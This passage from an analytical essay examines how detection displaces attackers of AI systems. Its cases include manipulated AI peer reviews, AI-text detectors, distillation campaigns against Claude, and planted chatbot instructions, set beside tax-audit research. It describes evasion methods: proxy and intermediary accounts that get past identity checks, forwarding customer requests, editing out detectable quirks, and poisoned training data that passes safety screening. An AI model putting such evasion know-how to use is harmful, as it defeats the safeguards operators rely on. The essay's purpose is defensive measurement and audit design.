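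The harm from manipulated AI reviews is probably still limited. At the AAAI conference in 2026, all 22,977 papers that reached full review in the main track received an official AI review, but these reviews contained no score or recommendation. Reviewers' unofficial use of AI may matter more. Russo Latona and colleagues estimate that at least 15.8% of the reviews for ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, were AI-assisted. The acceptance rate for borderline papers that received an AI-assisted review was 4.9 percentage points higher than for comparable papers that did not. AI-assisted reviews were slightly more lenient in general, so this is not evidence of manipulation, but it suggests that an AI's opinion can affect what gets published.

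Reviewers who break the rules on AI also face enforcement. For its 2026 meeting, the machine-learning conference ICML hid markers in the manuscripts it sent to reviewers, meant to leave a trace in any AI-written review. The 18 papers used the same technique, except that here the conference planted the text. The organisers checked the results by hand and penalised reviewers who had used AI after agreeing not to. In tests of a similar method by Rao and colleagues, the markers appeared in 98.6% of AI-written reviews. Reviewers now know about the markers and may look for ways around them.

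### How a detector can increase AI use

Schools, journals and conferences also try to detect AI-written text. Anyone who wants to avoid being flagged faces much the same choice as an attacker, even though a student who has an AI write an essay is not manipulating the AI.

Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, model a writer who decides how much of the work to give to an AI and how much to edit the result. The detector looks at one feature of the text, such as the number of stylistic quirks, and flags the text if the number is above a threshold. The writer tries to maximise

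quality − penalty if flagged − cost of own writing − cost of editing

An AI draft has more of the detected feature than the writer's own text would have, but it may be better in other ways.

A detector can increase AI use. Suppose a text with no quirks has a quality of 10, and each quirk lowers it by 1. The writer's own text would contain two quirks and an AI draft five, but the AI draft's slightly better arguments add 1. Writing the whole text oneself takes 1 unit of effort. Removing quirks takes 3 units for going through the text and another 0.5 for each quirk removed.

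Without a detector, the writer's own text yields 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 and the AI draft yields 11 − 5 = 6, so the writer does the work. Editing isn't worth it, because removing two quirks takes 4 in effort and improves the text by only 2. Suppose a school then introduces a detector that flags any text with a quirk, with a penalty of 10. The writer has to edit either way. The writer's own text now yields 10 − 1 − 4 = 5 and the AI draft yields 11 − 5.5 = 5.5, so the writer has the AI do the whole job.

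The writer had avoided using AI because of its quirks. Once the writer has to remove those quirks anyway, the better arguments and the saved effort are reason enough to use it. A heavier penalty doesn't help, because the writer is already avoiding the penalty, and Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that the effect can persist however severe it becomes.

The result in this example depends on the detector also flagging the writer's own text. If it flagged only texts with more than three quirks, the writer would keep working as before. Real detectors do flag human writing, and several studies have raised particular concerns about people writing in a second language. The writers whom detectors wrongly flag may therefore have the most reason to start using AI.

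A detector can also reduce AI use and still make the text worse. Suppose the AI's arguments add 4 instead of 1, and the writer has no time to edit. Without a detector, the writer leaves everything to the AI, and the text is worth 14 − 5 = 9. If a detector flags text with more than three quirks, the writer gives the AI only a third of the work. Quirks fall from five to three, but the text's value falls to 8.3 because most of the better arguments are lost.

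The number of quirks falls in both examples, and Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that in their model a detector never increases the feature it looks for. A school that judged its detector by counting quirks would therefore always see success or no change, regardless of what happened to AI use or essay quality.

Jagadeesan and colleagues looked for this fall in real writing. In each of five trials, they sampled 3,000 abstracts a month from computer-science papers on arXiv between 2013 and 2025. They divided the later part of the data into nine overlapping three-year windows and found the 100 words whose frequency changed most in each window. An AI model then sorted these into style words and topic words. Far more style words rose and then fell in the window from October 2022 to September 2025 than in any earlier one, while topic words changed much less.

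Chatbots came into wide use early in that window, and readers later began to treat words such as "delve" as signs of AI. Authors may have responded by deleting these words or telling the AI to avoid them. But newer models may use the words less, which would have changed the abstracts even if no author was trying to hide anything. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the two explanations. It would help to look at writing whose authors had no reason to hide their use of AI, such as product manuals. If use of these words fell just as fast there, the change probably came from the models.

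Even a direct count of AI-written papers can mislead. Wang and colleagues describe an audit of 969 position papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, another machine-learning conference. When the detector scored each document as a whole, 28.2% received the maximum AI score. When it scored 100-word passages, it marked only 12.7% with high confidence. A conference that switched from the first setting to the second would record a fall of more than half from one year to the next, even if authors behaved exactly as before.

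In the model, there are also conditions under which a detector can't increase AI use. One is that editing can't remove the detected feature. Another is that the feature improves the text, so removing it makes the text worse. The second condition is hard to meet with stylistic quirks. It fits distillation better, since developers look for huge numbers of requests about the same valuable skill, and a distiller that sends fewer of those requests collects less of what it wants.

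### Distillers after February 2026

Distillation is the best test so far of the prediction for AI systems, because Anthropic strengthened its defences during 2026 and reported on some of the same attackers more than once. Of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

Some of this distillation was already fairly subtle. Moonshot used several types of account, and one proxy network mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. These methods can't have been a response to the defences Anthropic announced in February, although earlier bans may have encouraged them. DeepSeek's accounts were easier to link to one another because they shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests.

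The campaigns then grew. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US lawmakers about 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, which it blamed on operators affiliated with Alibaba. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic attributed another 23 million to Moonshot between May and July and identified campaigns from seven Chinese laboratories in all. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* gives a headline figure of 151 million training queries for Alibaba alone. Better detection may explain part of the increase, since Anthropic can count only the exchanges it recognises, but there is no sign in these figures that the February measures deterred anyone.

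At least one distiller also used a different method. The Next Web reports that, according to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and displayed the answers as if its model Kimi had written them. In one ten-day period it sent almost 300,000 requests this way through 5,380 accounts, which is fewer than six per account per day, compared with about 26 in the Alibaba campaign. Real customers also ask about many different things, so their requests should lack the repetition that developers usually look for to recognise distillation.

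This looks like a switch to a subtler method, but it may have been a small one. The forwarded requests averaged about 30,000 a day, compared with about 250,000 a day for all of Moonshot's traffic over the three months. Unless traffic was unusually low during those ten days, most of it consisted of other kinds of requests. Moonshot may also have chosen the method mainly to please its customers with Claude's answers.

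The grey market for access to American models shows more clearly how people respond to successive barriers. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, and would-be users there face location blocks, phone verification, credit card requirements and live biometric checks. Uren, drawing on a profile by Zilan Qian, describes a supply chain for getting past these barriers. Some intermediaries provide foreign phone numbers and others handle payment. For identity checks they produce fake documents, and if those fail, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to complete the verification in person. An account opened by a real person is much harder to detect than one opened with a forged passport.

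Distillers can share the cost of recruiting people abroad with intermediaries' other customers, so it may not make them quit, as a high concealment cost does in the worked example. Most kinds of customer that Uren lists have nothing to do with distillation: professors, students, software developers and hobbyists who want to use the model. If it cost $60 to get an account through an identity check and 30 customers shared it, each would cover only $2. Some intermediaries also sell model makers records of their customers' requests and the model's answers, which the model makers can train on without opening an account themselves. Customers pay as much as 70% to 90% less than the official price, partly because of this extra income and partly because intermediaries exploit free sign-up credits and sometimes pass off cheaper models as better ones.

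Banning such an account does little to stop the distiller, who can buy records from another intermediary. Stricter identity checks may have indirectly helped distillers by driving ordinary users to intermediaries who sell those users' data.

In July Uren predicted that the market would adjust to any government restriction short of an outright ban. Three months later Anthropic reported that its new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. This is the best evidence that stronger defences can sharply reduce manipulation of an AI system. It also comes closer to measuring net harm than the number of banned accounts, because it reflects how much data the attackers took. But Anthropic calls the evidence early, and the distillers have had little time to respond.

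How much total distillation fell depends on how much of it Anthropic could see before the cut. Suppose distillers were taking 100 units of data, 80 of them in campaigns that Anthropic recognised. A 95% cut reduces the 80 to 4. Even if the unseen part then doubles from 20 to 40, the total falls to 44. The unseen part would have to grow almost fivefold to cancel out the cut. But if Anthropic had recognised only 20 of the 100 units, growth of about a quarter in the unseen part would be enough. Methods for estimating the unseen part exist, but nobody has published an estimate for distillation.

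The value of the data may also have fallen by less than its volume, since a distiller who can take only a little will presumably choose the most useful requests. Between 1% and 10% of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges would be 230,000 to 2.3 million, still more than the 150,000 that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February.

Distillers can also switch to another company's models. The advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as companies whose models DeepSeek drew on, and describes Chinese companies spreading their work over several providers to avoid detection at any one of them. If distillers replaced Claude's answers with those of another model, Anthropic's figures would improve, but the harm to the industry might not change. A combined count across the four companies would show whether this had happened, but none is public.

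Nearly all these numbers come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese technology. Anthropic later included SenseTime in its list of distillers. Neither of Tian's points is evidence of how many exchanges took place. The US agencies made similar accusations but gave only rough totals, so outsiders still can't check the trend.

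### Businesses with few sophisticated attackers

Unlike Anthropic, most operators of AI systems have no foreign laboratory trying to copy their systems. The owner of a furniture shop with a customer-service chatbot might reasonably ask why displacement should matter to the shop.

The evidence on planted instructions largely supports the owner. Because 54 templates account for 95% of the known cases, most of the people planting them presumably copied the text. Someone whose copied attack fails will probably give up or try another site, because they have no subtler version. They resemble the small attackers in the worked example, who quit at a detection rate that makes others switch methods. For a business that mainly faces such people, a filter against well-known attacks is worth having, and the fear of driving attackers to subtler methods is a poor reason to delay it.

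However, the 95% applies only to the instructions the search found. If the search missed as many as it found, the templates would cover less than half of the total, and if it missed three times as many, they would cover less than a quarter.

Skill is also getting easier to acquire. A September threat report by Anthropic (2026) describes an activist with stolen access keys and various people seeking money who each kept up campaigns against several victims. A year earlier, such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators. The report adds that investigators can no longer use an attack's sophistication to judge who is behind it. These people used AI to attack other computer systems, but the same help is available to anyone who wants to manipulate a chatbot.

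The shop also depends on the company that developed its chatbot's model, and that company does have determined attackers. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that harmful training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misbehave. Corrupting a widely used model this way could affect every business that relies on it, and a filter on the shop's own website would not prevent that.

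## Measuring what detection misses

The number of attacks in an operator's log depends on how many attacks there were and what share the detector caught, and the operator can't observe the two separately. The count can fall because attackers gave up or because they moved to a method the detector misses, and it can rise because there were more attacks or because the detector improved.

Suppose a detector caught 400 of 1,000 attacks last quarter. The table gives several versions of this quarter, with invented numbers.

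| What happened | Attacks | Share caught | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 1,000 | 40% | 400 | 600 |
| Better detector, most attackers quit | 125 | 80% | 100 | 25 |
| Better detector, some quit, 700 attacks use a method it never catches | 825 | 12% | 100 | 725 |
| Better detector, attackers carry on | 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 200 |
| Same detector, twice as many attacks | 2,000 | 40% | 800 | 1,200 |

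The operator sees only the attacks that were caught. If catches fall to 100 after an upgrade, the number of missed attacks may have dropped to 25 or risen to 725, and the log would look the same either way. To tell which happened, the operator needs information from outside the detector. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, has collected such information for decades, yet for years it still missed much of the evasion by the richest Americans.

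### Random audits of the very rich

Most tax audits target people who look suspicious, so their results can't be extrapolated to everyone else. The IRS therefore also audits a random sample. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) examined 105,167 of these random audits for tax years 2006 to 2013. Auditors found that people had failed to report about 4% of their true income, by mistake or on purpose. The rate they found was similar for most income groups but only 0.6% for the top 0.01%, the lowest of any group.

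The IRS's targeted audits gave a first reason to doubt the results of its random audits. In an average year, the targeted audits covered 17% of the top 0.01% and found $967 million in unpaid tax. Even if everyone else in the group had paid in full, that would be 1.2% of the tax the group owed, while the random audits implied less than 0.05%. Few of the random audits were of people this rich, so chance could explain the gap if the targeted audits found all of the group's evasion. It can't explain the gap if they found only half, and they are unlikely to have found everything by checking a sixth of the group.

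Better evidence came from a crackdown on offshore accounts that began in 2008. The US government took legal action against foreign banks and let evaders avoid prosecution by disclosing their accounts. Tens of thousands of people came forward, and the IRS had already audited some of them at random. For 98 of these audited people, the auditors had specifically checked whether they were reporting their foreign accounts, and had noticed a problem in fewer than five cases.

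This comparison is biased, since anyone caught in a random audit had no secret left to disclose. But the auditors hardly ever found undeclared foreign accounts in the rest of the random sample either, whereas nearly 7% of the top 0.01% came forward to disclose them.

The other gap concerned pass-through businesses, whose profits are taxed on the owners' personal returns. In 2007 the highest earners received about 45% of their income through such businesses. Auditors usually checked the owner's return but not the business's. They found about 5% of pass-through income unreported, compared with 37% for sole proprietors, whose accounts they examined directly. When the IRS audited a random sample of 4,515 S corporations, a common type of pass-through business, for 2003 and 2004, it found 19.5% of profits unreported.

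Even those audits probably missed a good deal. They found only about 5% of profits unreported at large S corporations owned by the top 0.1%. Yet high-income owners of large S corporations were especially likely to use "micro-captive" insurance, in which a business pays deductible premiums to an offshore insurer that its owner also owns. An internal IRS review found that most of these arrangements were abusive.

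### Who hides the missing income

Guyton and colleagues had to estimate the missing income from assumptions. Their main estimate for offshore accounts starts with $1,058 billion of American wealth in tax havens in 2007. If 95% of that wealth was hidden and earned 6% a year, its owners failed to report $60 billion of income. More cautious assumptions give just under $30 billion, and less cautious ones give $165 billion. For pass-through businesses, the main estimate assumes that owners at every income level failed to report 20% of business profits.

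The next table shows each group's share of all unreported income, before and after adding these amounts to what the random audits found.

| Income group | Random audits only | Low estimate | Main estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 90% | 61% | 50% | 42% | 34% |
| Next 9% | 28% | 30% | 25% | 22% |
| Top 1%, excluding the top 0.1% | 9% | 15% | 17% | 18% |
| Top 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 16% | 26% |

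In the main estimate, the top 1% failed to report 9.2% of their true income, four times the 2.3% that auditors found. The low and high estimates are 5.6% and 14.9%. In an earlier version of the paper, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2023) gave a single preferred correction, which raised the top 1%'s unreported income by half. The range in the new version better reflects how little is known about income that auditors didn't find.

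### Why the richest use methods that audits miss

Guyton and colleagues extend Allingham and Sandmo's model of tax evasion to explain the pattern. In their version, a taxpayer can pay a fixed cost for a method that lowers the chance of detection, such as an offshore company. As with the export zones in the Philippines, the cost is worth paying once enough money is at stake. In the model, this happens at high enough incomes, as long as people who get richer still want to hide a substantial share of their income.

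For example, suppose people have the logarithmic utility used earlier, owe 30% of their income in tax, and face a fine equal to the tax they evade. Reducing their chance of detection from 0.4 to 0.3 is worth about 6% of after-tax income, which is $4,200 for someone earning $100,000 and $42,000 for someone earning $1 million. If an adviser charges $20,000 for the arrangement, only people who earn more than about $474,000 gain from it.

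More frequent audits make concealment more attractive if the extra audits catch only ordinary evasion. If the chance of detecting ordinary evasion rises to 0.45 while the chance of detecting the concealed method stays at 0.3, the adviser becomes worth hiring at an income of about $384,000. The IRS audited the rich far more often than other people but mostly didn't detect the sophisticated methods, so its audits may have encouraged the evasion they missed. Guyton and colleagues offer this as an explanation but don't test whether more audits led to more concealment.

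### Random deep audits

Guyton and colleagues stress that random selection wasn't the problem with these audits. Selecting returns at random avoids the bias of auditing only suspicious returns, but it doesn't help auditors recognise evasion that the audit procedure doesn't cover. Similarly, an AI operator that read every request from 1,000 random accounts could miss a distillation campaign unless it also compared the accounts with one another.

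Deep audits are expensive, and most of the money goes on checking innocent people. If one request in 1,000 is manipulation, a random sample of 1,000 contains one case on average, and more than a third of samples that size contain none. Even if an operator finds nothing in 1,000 requests, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 attacks in a million requests. The IRS gets more from its sample by including extra high earners and giving each one less weight in the totals. An operator could do the same with types of account that attackers have often used.

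### Planted attacks and independent testers

Instead of searching for rare cases, an operator can plant some. Staff mix harmless imitations of attacks into the system's ordinary traffic and count how many the detector and the reviewers catch. If they catch 150 of 200, the catch rate is 75%. An operator that also caught 300 real attacks could estimate that there were about 400 in all.

The estimate is reliable only if the planted attacks resemble the real ones. If attackers also made 700 attempts with a method that nobody on the staff had thought of, the estimate would still be 400. For the same reason, a planted test can usually show why logged catches rose, but not why they fell. Suppose catches double to 800. If the catch rate on planted attacks has also doubled, there are probably no more attacks than before. But if catches fall to 100, planted overt attacks will be caught 80% of the time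 whether the attackers have quit or switched methods.

Reviewers must not know which cases are planted, or they will look harder at them. Developers who use planted attacks to improve the detector need new ones for the next test, since the detector may have learned to recognise the old ones without getting better at catching others.

Staff who built a detector tend to test it on the attacks they had in mind when they built it. Independent testers are more likely to try other attacks. If one gets through, the operator learns that a gap exists, but not whether any attacker uses it. If none gets through, how much the operator can conclude depends on how hard the testers tried. A laboratory that can spend a year on the problem may still succeed where testers failed after two weeks.

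The time and money testers need to find a working subtle method also provide a rough estimate of the concealment cost, which is otherwise hard to get and determines when attackers switch. An operator should therefore ask testers to record their hours as well as list the gaps they find.

### Measuring harm without the detector

Some effects of manipulation are visible even if no attack is caught. An operator worried about planted recommendations could ask its assistant the same neutral questions every week, such as which cloud supplier suits a small firm, and track how often it recommends each company first. Customer complaints and fraud losses are cruder measures of manipulation's effects.

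Guyton and colleagues used a source of this kind for their offshore wealth figure, which rests partly on international statistics about who owns bank deposits in tax havens, not on audits. *Approaches for Estimating Noncompliance* (1999) lists comparing estimates from separate datasets as one of three ways to measure how many people break a rule, along with studying a small group intensively and correcting statistically for undetected cases.

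Outcome measures seldom show who the attacker is, and they also change for reasons other than manipulation. A supplier may rank first more often because its product has improved. Some harm also appears late, because false articles can enter a training set months before anyone uses the model. Copying a model through distillation leaves no trace in the service its customers receive, so the operator would have to look for the effects in the rival's model.

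### Searching old records again

In 1976 the IRS had examiners audit a set of returns in the usual way. Other examiners then rechecked some of the returns using records about the taxpayers that auditors didn't normally see, and found a considerable amount of evasion that the first round had missed. The IRS used this and some smaller studies to calculate multipliers for its usual audit findings. These ranged from 1, for some items where it assumed that audits found everything, to 3.28.

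An AI operator that keeps its logs can search them again whenever its tools improve. This can show whether a higher count comes from a better detector or from more attacks. Suppose the old detector found 400 attacks last quarter and a new one finds 800 this quarter. If the new detector also finds 800 in last quarter's logs, attacks probably haven't increased, but if it finds only 400 there, they probably have.

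Operators can re-examine only the records they have kept, which privacy rules may limit, and they will find only what the new tool can recognise. Khodayari and colleagues searched the web for a list of known phrases, and repeating that search on older pages would still miss any phrase not on the list. Re-examination may also find manipulation too late to prevent harm.

### Correcting for undetected cases

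Statisticians can estimate some of what auditors miss by comparing auditors with one another. *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein, 1991) does this with a method called detection-controlled estimation. Suppose three examiners audit similar returns and find averages of $900, $600 and $300 in hidden income per return. Since the returns are similar, the examiners who found less must have missed something. If the best examiner finds all the hidden income, the true average is $900 and the detected average is $600, so the tax authority should multiply its findings by 1.5. If the best examiner finds only three-quarters of it, the true average is $1,200 and the multiplier is 2.

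Feinstein's model has one equation for how much a taxpayer hides, given income, occupation and other characteristics, and another for the fraction that the examiner detects. Feinstein fitted it to audits from 1982 and 1985, and estimated a separate effect for each examiner who had handled at least 15 of the returns, 43 examiners a year. The average examiner found about half of what taxpayers hid. The multipliers for getting from the detected amount to the total were 1.94 and 1.96, with a likely range of roughly 1.6 to 2.4. The resulting estimate of all unpaid tax in 1987 was $83.7 billion, close to the $84.9 billion that the IRS had calculated mainly from its 1976 re-examination.

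That agreement is encouraging, but Feinstein warned that the absolute level of detection is hard to establish. If auditors find evasion on 10% of returns, they might be catching half of the 20% of people who evade, or a fifth of the 50% who do. Distinguishing these cases with the model requires assumptions about its equations. One of Feinstein's results looked wrong because examiners seemed to miss a larger share of overstated deductions than of hidden income, although deductions leave more paperwork. Feinstein suggested giving a set of reference cases to exceptionally good examiners and measuring the others against them. Planted attacks would work better as reference cases because the operator knows the right answer for certain.

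The IRS has used versions of the method in its official estimates for tax years since 2001. These versions assume that some auditors catch everything. Guyton and colleagues reject that assumption for offshore accounts and pass-through businesses, because comparing auditors can't measure evasion that almost none of them can find. The statistical correction raises unreported income from 3.8% of true income to 10.7%, but mostly adds evasion that a better auditor would have caught with the same procedures. Including offshore and pass-through evasion raises the total by a further 11% to 29%. For the top 1%, including this evasion raises the unreported share of income from 12.4% to 17.1% in the main estimate.

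A single corrected total also may not show where the problem is. According to Tax Notes' *TIGTA Recommends IRS Revamp Its Tax Gap Calculations*, a US Treasury inspector advised the IRS to estimate offshore evasion and the informal economy separately.

An AI operator could apply the method to its human reviewers if it assigned cases to them at random. Without random assignment, the reviewer who found the most attacks may simply have received the worst cases. Using several AI models as reviewers would be cheaper, but models trained on the same examples may all miss the same attacks, which would make the correction too small.

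### Simulating the next scheme

All these measures concern attacks that have already happened. Promoters of tax shelters often have a new scheme ready soon after auditors learn to recognise the old one. When US auditors changed their checks to detect a shelter called BOSS, the new checks missed a variant later called Son of BOSS. Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting tax evasion*, tried to anticipate such variants by letting schemes and audit rules evolve against each other in a simulation.

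A scheme in their program is a sequence of transactions between taxpayers and partnerships, each of which looks legal by itself. The program applies the tax rules and works out how large a deductible loss the sequence creates. An audit score sheet then rates how suspicious the sequence looks, from 0 to 1. The scheme's success is

deductible loss × (1 − audit score)

and the score sheet's success is the negative of the same number. A scheme that creates a loss of $1 million but has an audit score of 0.9 is worth $100,000. A variant that creates only $600,000 but scores 0.2 is worth $480,000, so the program keeps the variant and makes new versions of it. Score sheets that recognise the variant then do better, which favours yet another scheme. Hemberg and colleagues report that the two sides went through repeated cycles, as predators and prey do in nature.

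The simulation doesn't need taxpayers' data, and it could reveal a scheme to auditors before anyone uses it. But it can find only schemes built from the transactions and rules that its designers included, and it can't estimate how many people would use them. Hemberg and colleagues demonstrated it on a known tax scheme, iBOB, which is an easier test than predicting an unknown one.

An AI operator could use a closed copy of its system to run a similar contest between a program that varies known attacks and a detector that learns to catch them. The attacking program's score would have to include each attack's effect on the target model. Otherwise the program would mostly produce text that gets past the detector because the text no longer affects the model.

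### Signs of displacement

The clearest sign that attackers have switched methods is a fall in flags with no fall in harm. Suppose one in ten of the missed attacks in the first table leads to a complaint. Complaints would start at 60 a quarter, then either drop to two or three if most attackers had quit or rise to about 72 if many had switched. Even a rough count of complaints could show which had happened, provided people notice the effects of the subtle method as readily as those of the overt one.

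Attackers who know or guess a detector's threshold may stay just below it, as Philippine importers did by declaring shipments under the inspection limit. Suppose an operator reviews every account that sends more than 1,000 requests a day. If 200 accounts usually send 800 to 900 requests and 190 send 900 to 1,000, a jump in the second group to 600 would be suspicious. Honest customers also cluster below limits, especially published ones, so to tell the two apart, the operator could move the threshold without announcing it. Attackers who test the system will probably adjust to the new threshold, while customers who only read the published rules will keep to the old one.

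Growth in a channel that nobody audits is a weaker sign, because channels grow for many reasons, and few operators will have a sudden rule change and a comparison group, as Yang did for the Philippine export zones. American pass-through businesses are a less certain case. Their share of the top 1%'s income rose from 11% to 36% between 1980 and 2019, and by the end of that period the IRS was auditing only about 0.05% of them a year. But pass-through income had been growing steadily since long before the offshore crackdown, so its growth is poor evidence that the crackdown pushed the rich to move their income there.

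## Choosing what, whom and when to audit

An operator that knows roughly what its detector misses still can't look closely at everything, because reviewers' time, identity checks and comparisons across accounts cost money. It has to choose which channels to audit, which cases to pick in each, and when to check them. Attackers respond to all of these choices, as Philippine importers did when they moved to a route that nobody inspected.

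### The cheapest way to cheat

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, model an institution that scores applicants and can also audit what they claim. An applicant who falls short of the passing score can improve honestly or fake one of the things that count toward the score. Each thing that applicants can fake is a separate channel with its own audit rate, and the price of faking on a channel is

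direct cost of the fake + chance of detection × what the applicant loses if caught

The applicant takes the cheapest route to a pass, or gives up if every route costs more than a pass is worth.

Their example is a lender that looks at income, a credential and self-reported assets. The applicant needs one more point. Earning the credential costs 0.6, and nobody can forge it. Inflating income costs 0.3 and overstating assets costs 0.2. A loan is worth 1 to the applicant, and an applicant who gets caught loses 1, so getting caught is 2 worse than succeeding.

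If the lender audits 5% of both income and asset claims, faking income costs the applicant 0.3 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.4 and faking assets costs 0.3, so the applicant overstates assets. If the lender audits 40%, the costs rise to 1.1 and 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead of faking either.

Now suppose the lender sees that all the cheating involves assets and raises the audit rate on assets alone to 40%. Faking assets now costs 1.0, but faking income still costs 0.4, so the applicant inflates income instead and faces the same 5% chance of detection as before.

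| Audit rate on income | Audit rate on assets | Price of faking income | Price of faking assets | Cheapest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.40 | 0.30 | Overstate assets |
| 5% | 40% | 0.40 | 1.00 | Inflate income |
| 40% | 5% | 1.10 | 0.30 | Overstate assets |
| 16% | 21% | 0.62 | 0.62 | Earn the credential (0.60) |
| 40% | 40% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Earn the credential (0.60) |

Most of the money spent on auditing assets in the second row is wasted. Once the audit rate on assets reaches 10%, faking assets costs as much as faking income, and further asset audits only reinforce the applicant's decision to switch to faking income. Rates of 16% and 21% stop both kinds of cheating with less auditing in total than 5% and 40%. Higher rates deter nobody else, and they do harm if audits sometimes flag honest people by mistake.

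The low rates are enough because the applicant has an honest alternative. An applicant who couldn't pass honestly would cheat until faking cost as much as the loan was worth, so deterring them would take audit rates of 35% on income and 40% on assets. A marketing firm that plants instructions for chatbots could improve its product page instead, but a distiller in a country where the model isn't on sale has no honest alternative, so deterring it takes more auditing.

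The lender can also make a channel less attractive by relying on it less. If the lender gave half as many points for assets, the applicant would have to overstate them twice as much, and the direct cost would rise from 0.2 to 0.4. But honest applicants with real assets would also lose points. For Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, the main reason to audit is that it lets an institution keep using information that is valuable but easy to fake. An assistant that ignored all product information on web pages would be safe from recommendations planted there, but it would be little help with shopping.

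The applicant uses only one channel because, in this model, the chance of detection depends on which claims are false, not on how false they are. If auditors notice large lies more easily than small ones, an applicant may do better by telling several small lies. Distillers who spread their requests over thousands of accounts use a similar tactic.

### Dividing audits between channels

In practice, people who cheat differ in how much they save by faking instead of acting honestly. A person stops cheating once the audit rate multiplied by the loss from detection exceeds that saving. If the loss is 2, each extra percentage point of auditing raises the expected loss by 0.02 and stops the people whose savings fall within that increase.

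Suppose 1,000 people fake their income, with savings spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, and 600 others fake their assets, with savings spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. An extra point of auditing stops 50 people on the income channel or 120 on the assets channel. A lender that has 15 points of auditing should put 5 on assets, which stops all 600 people there, and 10 on income, which stops 500. That stops 1,100 people, while putting all 15 points on income would stop only 750, even though that channel has more cheats and they save more.

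Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove a general version of this rule, in which the next dollar should go to the channel where it stops the most valuable group of cheats. At the best allocation, the last dollar spent on each partly audited channel gives the same return.

The proof assumes that nobody switches channels, which is a serious limitation here. If the 600 people who fake assets could just as easily inflate their income, many would switch instead of stopping. The lender would then have to raise audit rates in small steps and recalculate everyone's cheapest route after each one. The rule suits an operator whose channels attract different people, such as shopkeepers who plant instructions on web pages and laboratories that run fraudulent accounts. It can mislead an operator about a single well-funded attacker who can use either channel.

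Even the best allocation usually leaves some cheating. Suppose 1,000 people would each save 0.4 by faking, and their losses if caught are spread evenly between 1 and 5. Someone who would lose 4 is deterred at an audit rate of 10%, while someone who would lose 1 is deterred only at 40%. Suppose each percentage point of auditing costs as much as the harm done by 25 cheats.

| Audit rate | People who stop | Cost of auditing, in cheats' worth of harm | Net benefit |
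|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| 20% | 750 | 500 | 250 |
| 30% | 917 | 750 | 167 |
| 40% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The best rate is 20%, which leaves 250 people cheating. So an operator that finds some manipulation after setting up its audits can't conclude that the audits have failed.

The people who continue despite audits are those with the least to lose, such as attackers with disposable accounts. In the calculation, they count as no more harmful than anyone else. If they also take the most, as large distillers do, the operator has a reason to audit more than the calculation suggests or to find a way to make detection hurt them.

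### Attackers with more than one way in

Allocating audits becomes much harder when each attacker can use several channels, because auditing one of an attacker's channels achieves nothing unless the operator also audits the others. Suppose an operator has eight channels and enough reviewers to audit three of them properly. Four groups of attackers can each use web pages and a second channel that no other group uses. Three more groups can each use a different pair of channels from uploaded files, email and stored memories.

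An operator stops three groups by auditing files, email and memories, but only two by auditing web pages and two of the other channels, even though web pages are the most popular channel.

With eight channels, there are only 56 ways to choose three to audit, so the operator can check every combination. With 100 channels and enough staff to audit 20, there are more than 500 billion billion combinations. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that the problem is as hard as a well-known network problem, finding the group of points with the most links among them. Nobody expects a fast general solution to that problem.

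The problem is hard partly because the number of reviewers is fixed. If the operator can buy any number of audits at a set price, an efficient method finds the best plan, at least for an operator that counts only the attackers it deters. A company that hires reviewers as needed therefore has an easier planning problem than one with a fixed team. Merging or closing channels also helps, because the best plan is easy to compute exactly when there are only a few channels.

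### Learning from the audits themselves

All these calculations require the operator to know what attackers save by cheating. An operator that doesn't know can try different audit rates and watch the results. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti measure how much worse the operator does while experimenting by comparing its total results with those of the best fixed audit rates. They assume that the operator sees only its overall result in each round and never learns what a deterred attacker would have done.

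The operator learns fairly quickly if attackers' savings vary smoothly and each attacker has one channel, needing about four times as many rounds to halve its average loss. It needs about eight times as many if attackers come in clumps, as they might if 1,000 of them bought the same tool. Those 1,000 would all stop at the same audit rate, say 20%, so an operator that tried 19% would see no sign that it was close.

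With many overlapping channels, learning may be too slow to be useful. For ten channels, the method that Ebrahimi and Franceschetti analyse must run for roughly 4,000 times as many rounds to halve the guaranteed limit on its average loss. A better method may exist, but an operator with that many channels shouldn't count on finding good audit rates by trial and error. Attackers who persist can also skew the results by cheating less while the operator tests low rates.

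### Auditing people who turn out to be honest

Once the operator has chosen a channel, it has to choose which cases to audit. The classic results come from research on tax audits. In 1985 Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde compared auditing everyone at the same rate with a cutoff rule, in which the tax authority audits everyone who reports less than a certain income and no one else. They found that the cutoff rule does at least as well, provided the authority can commit to it.

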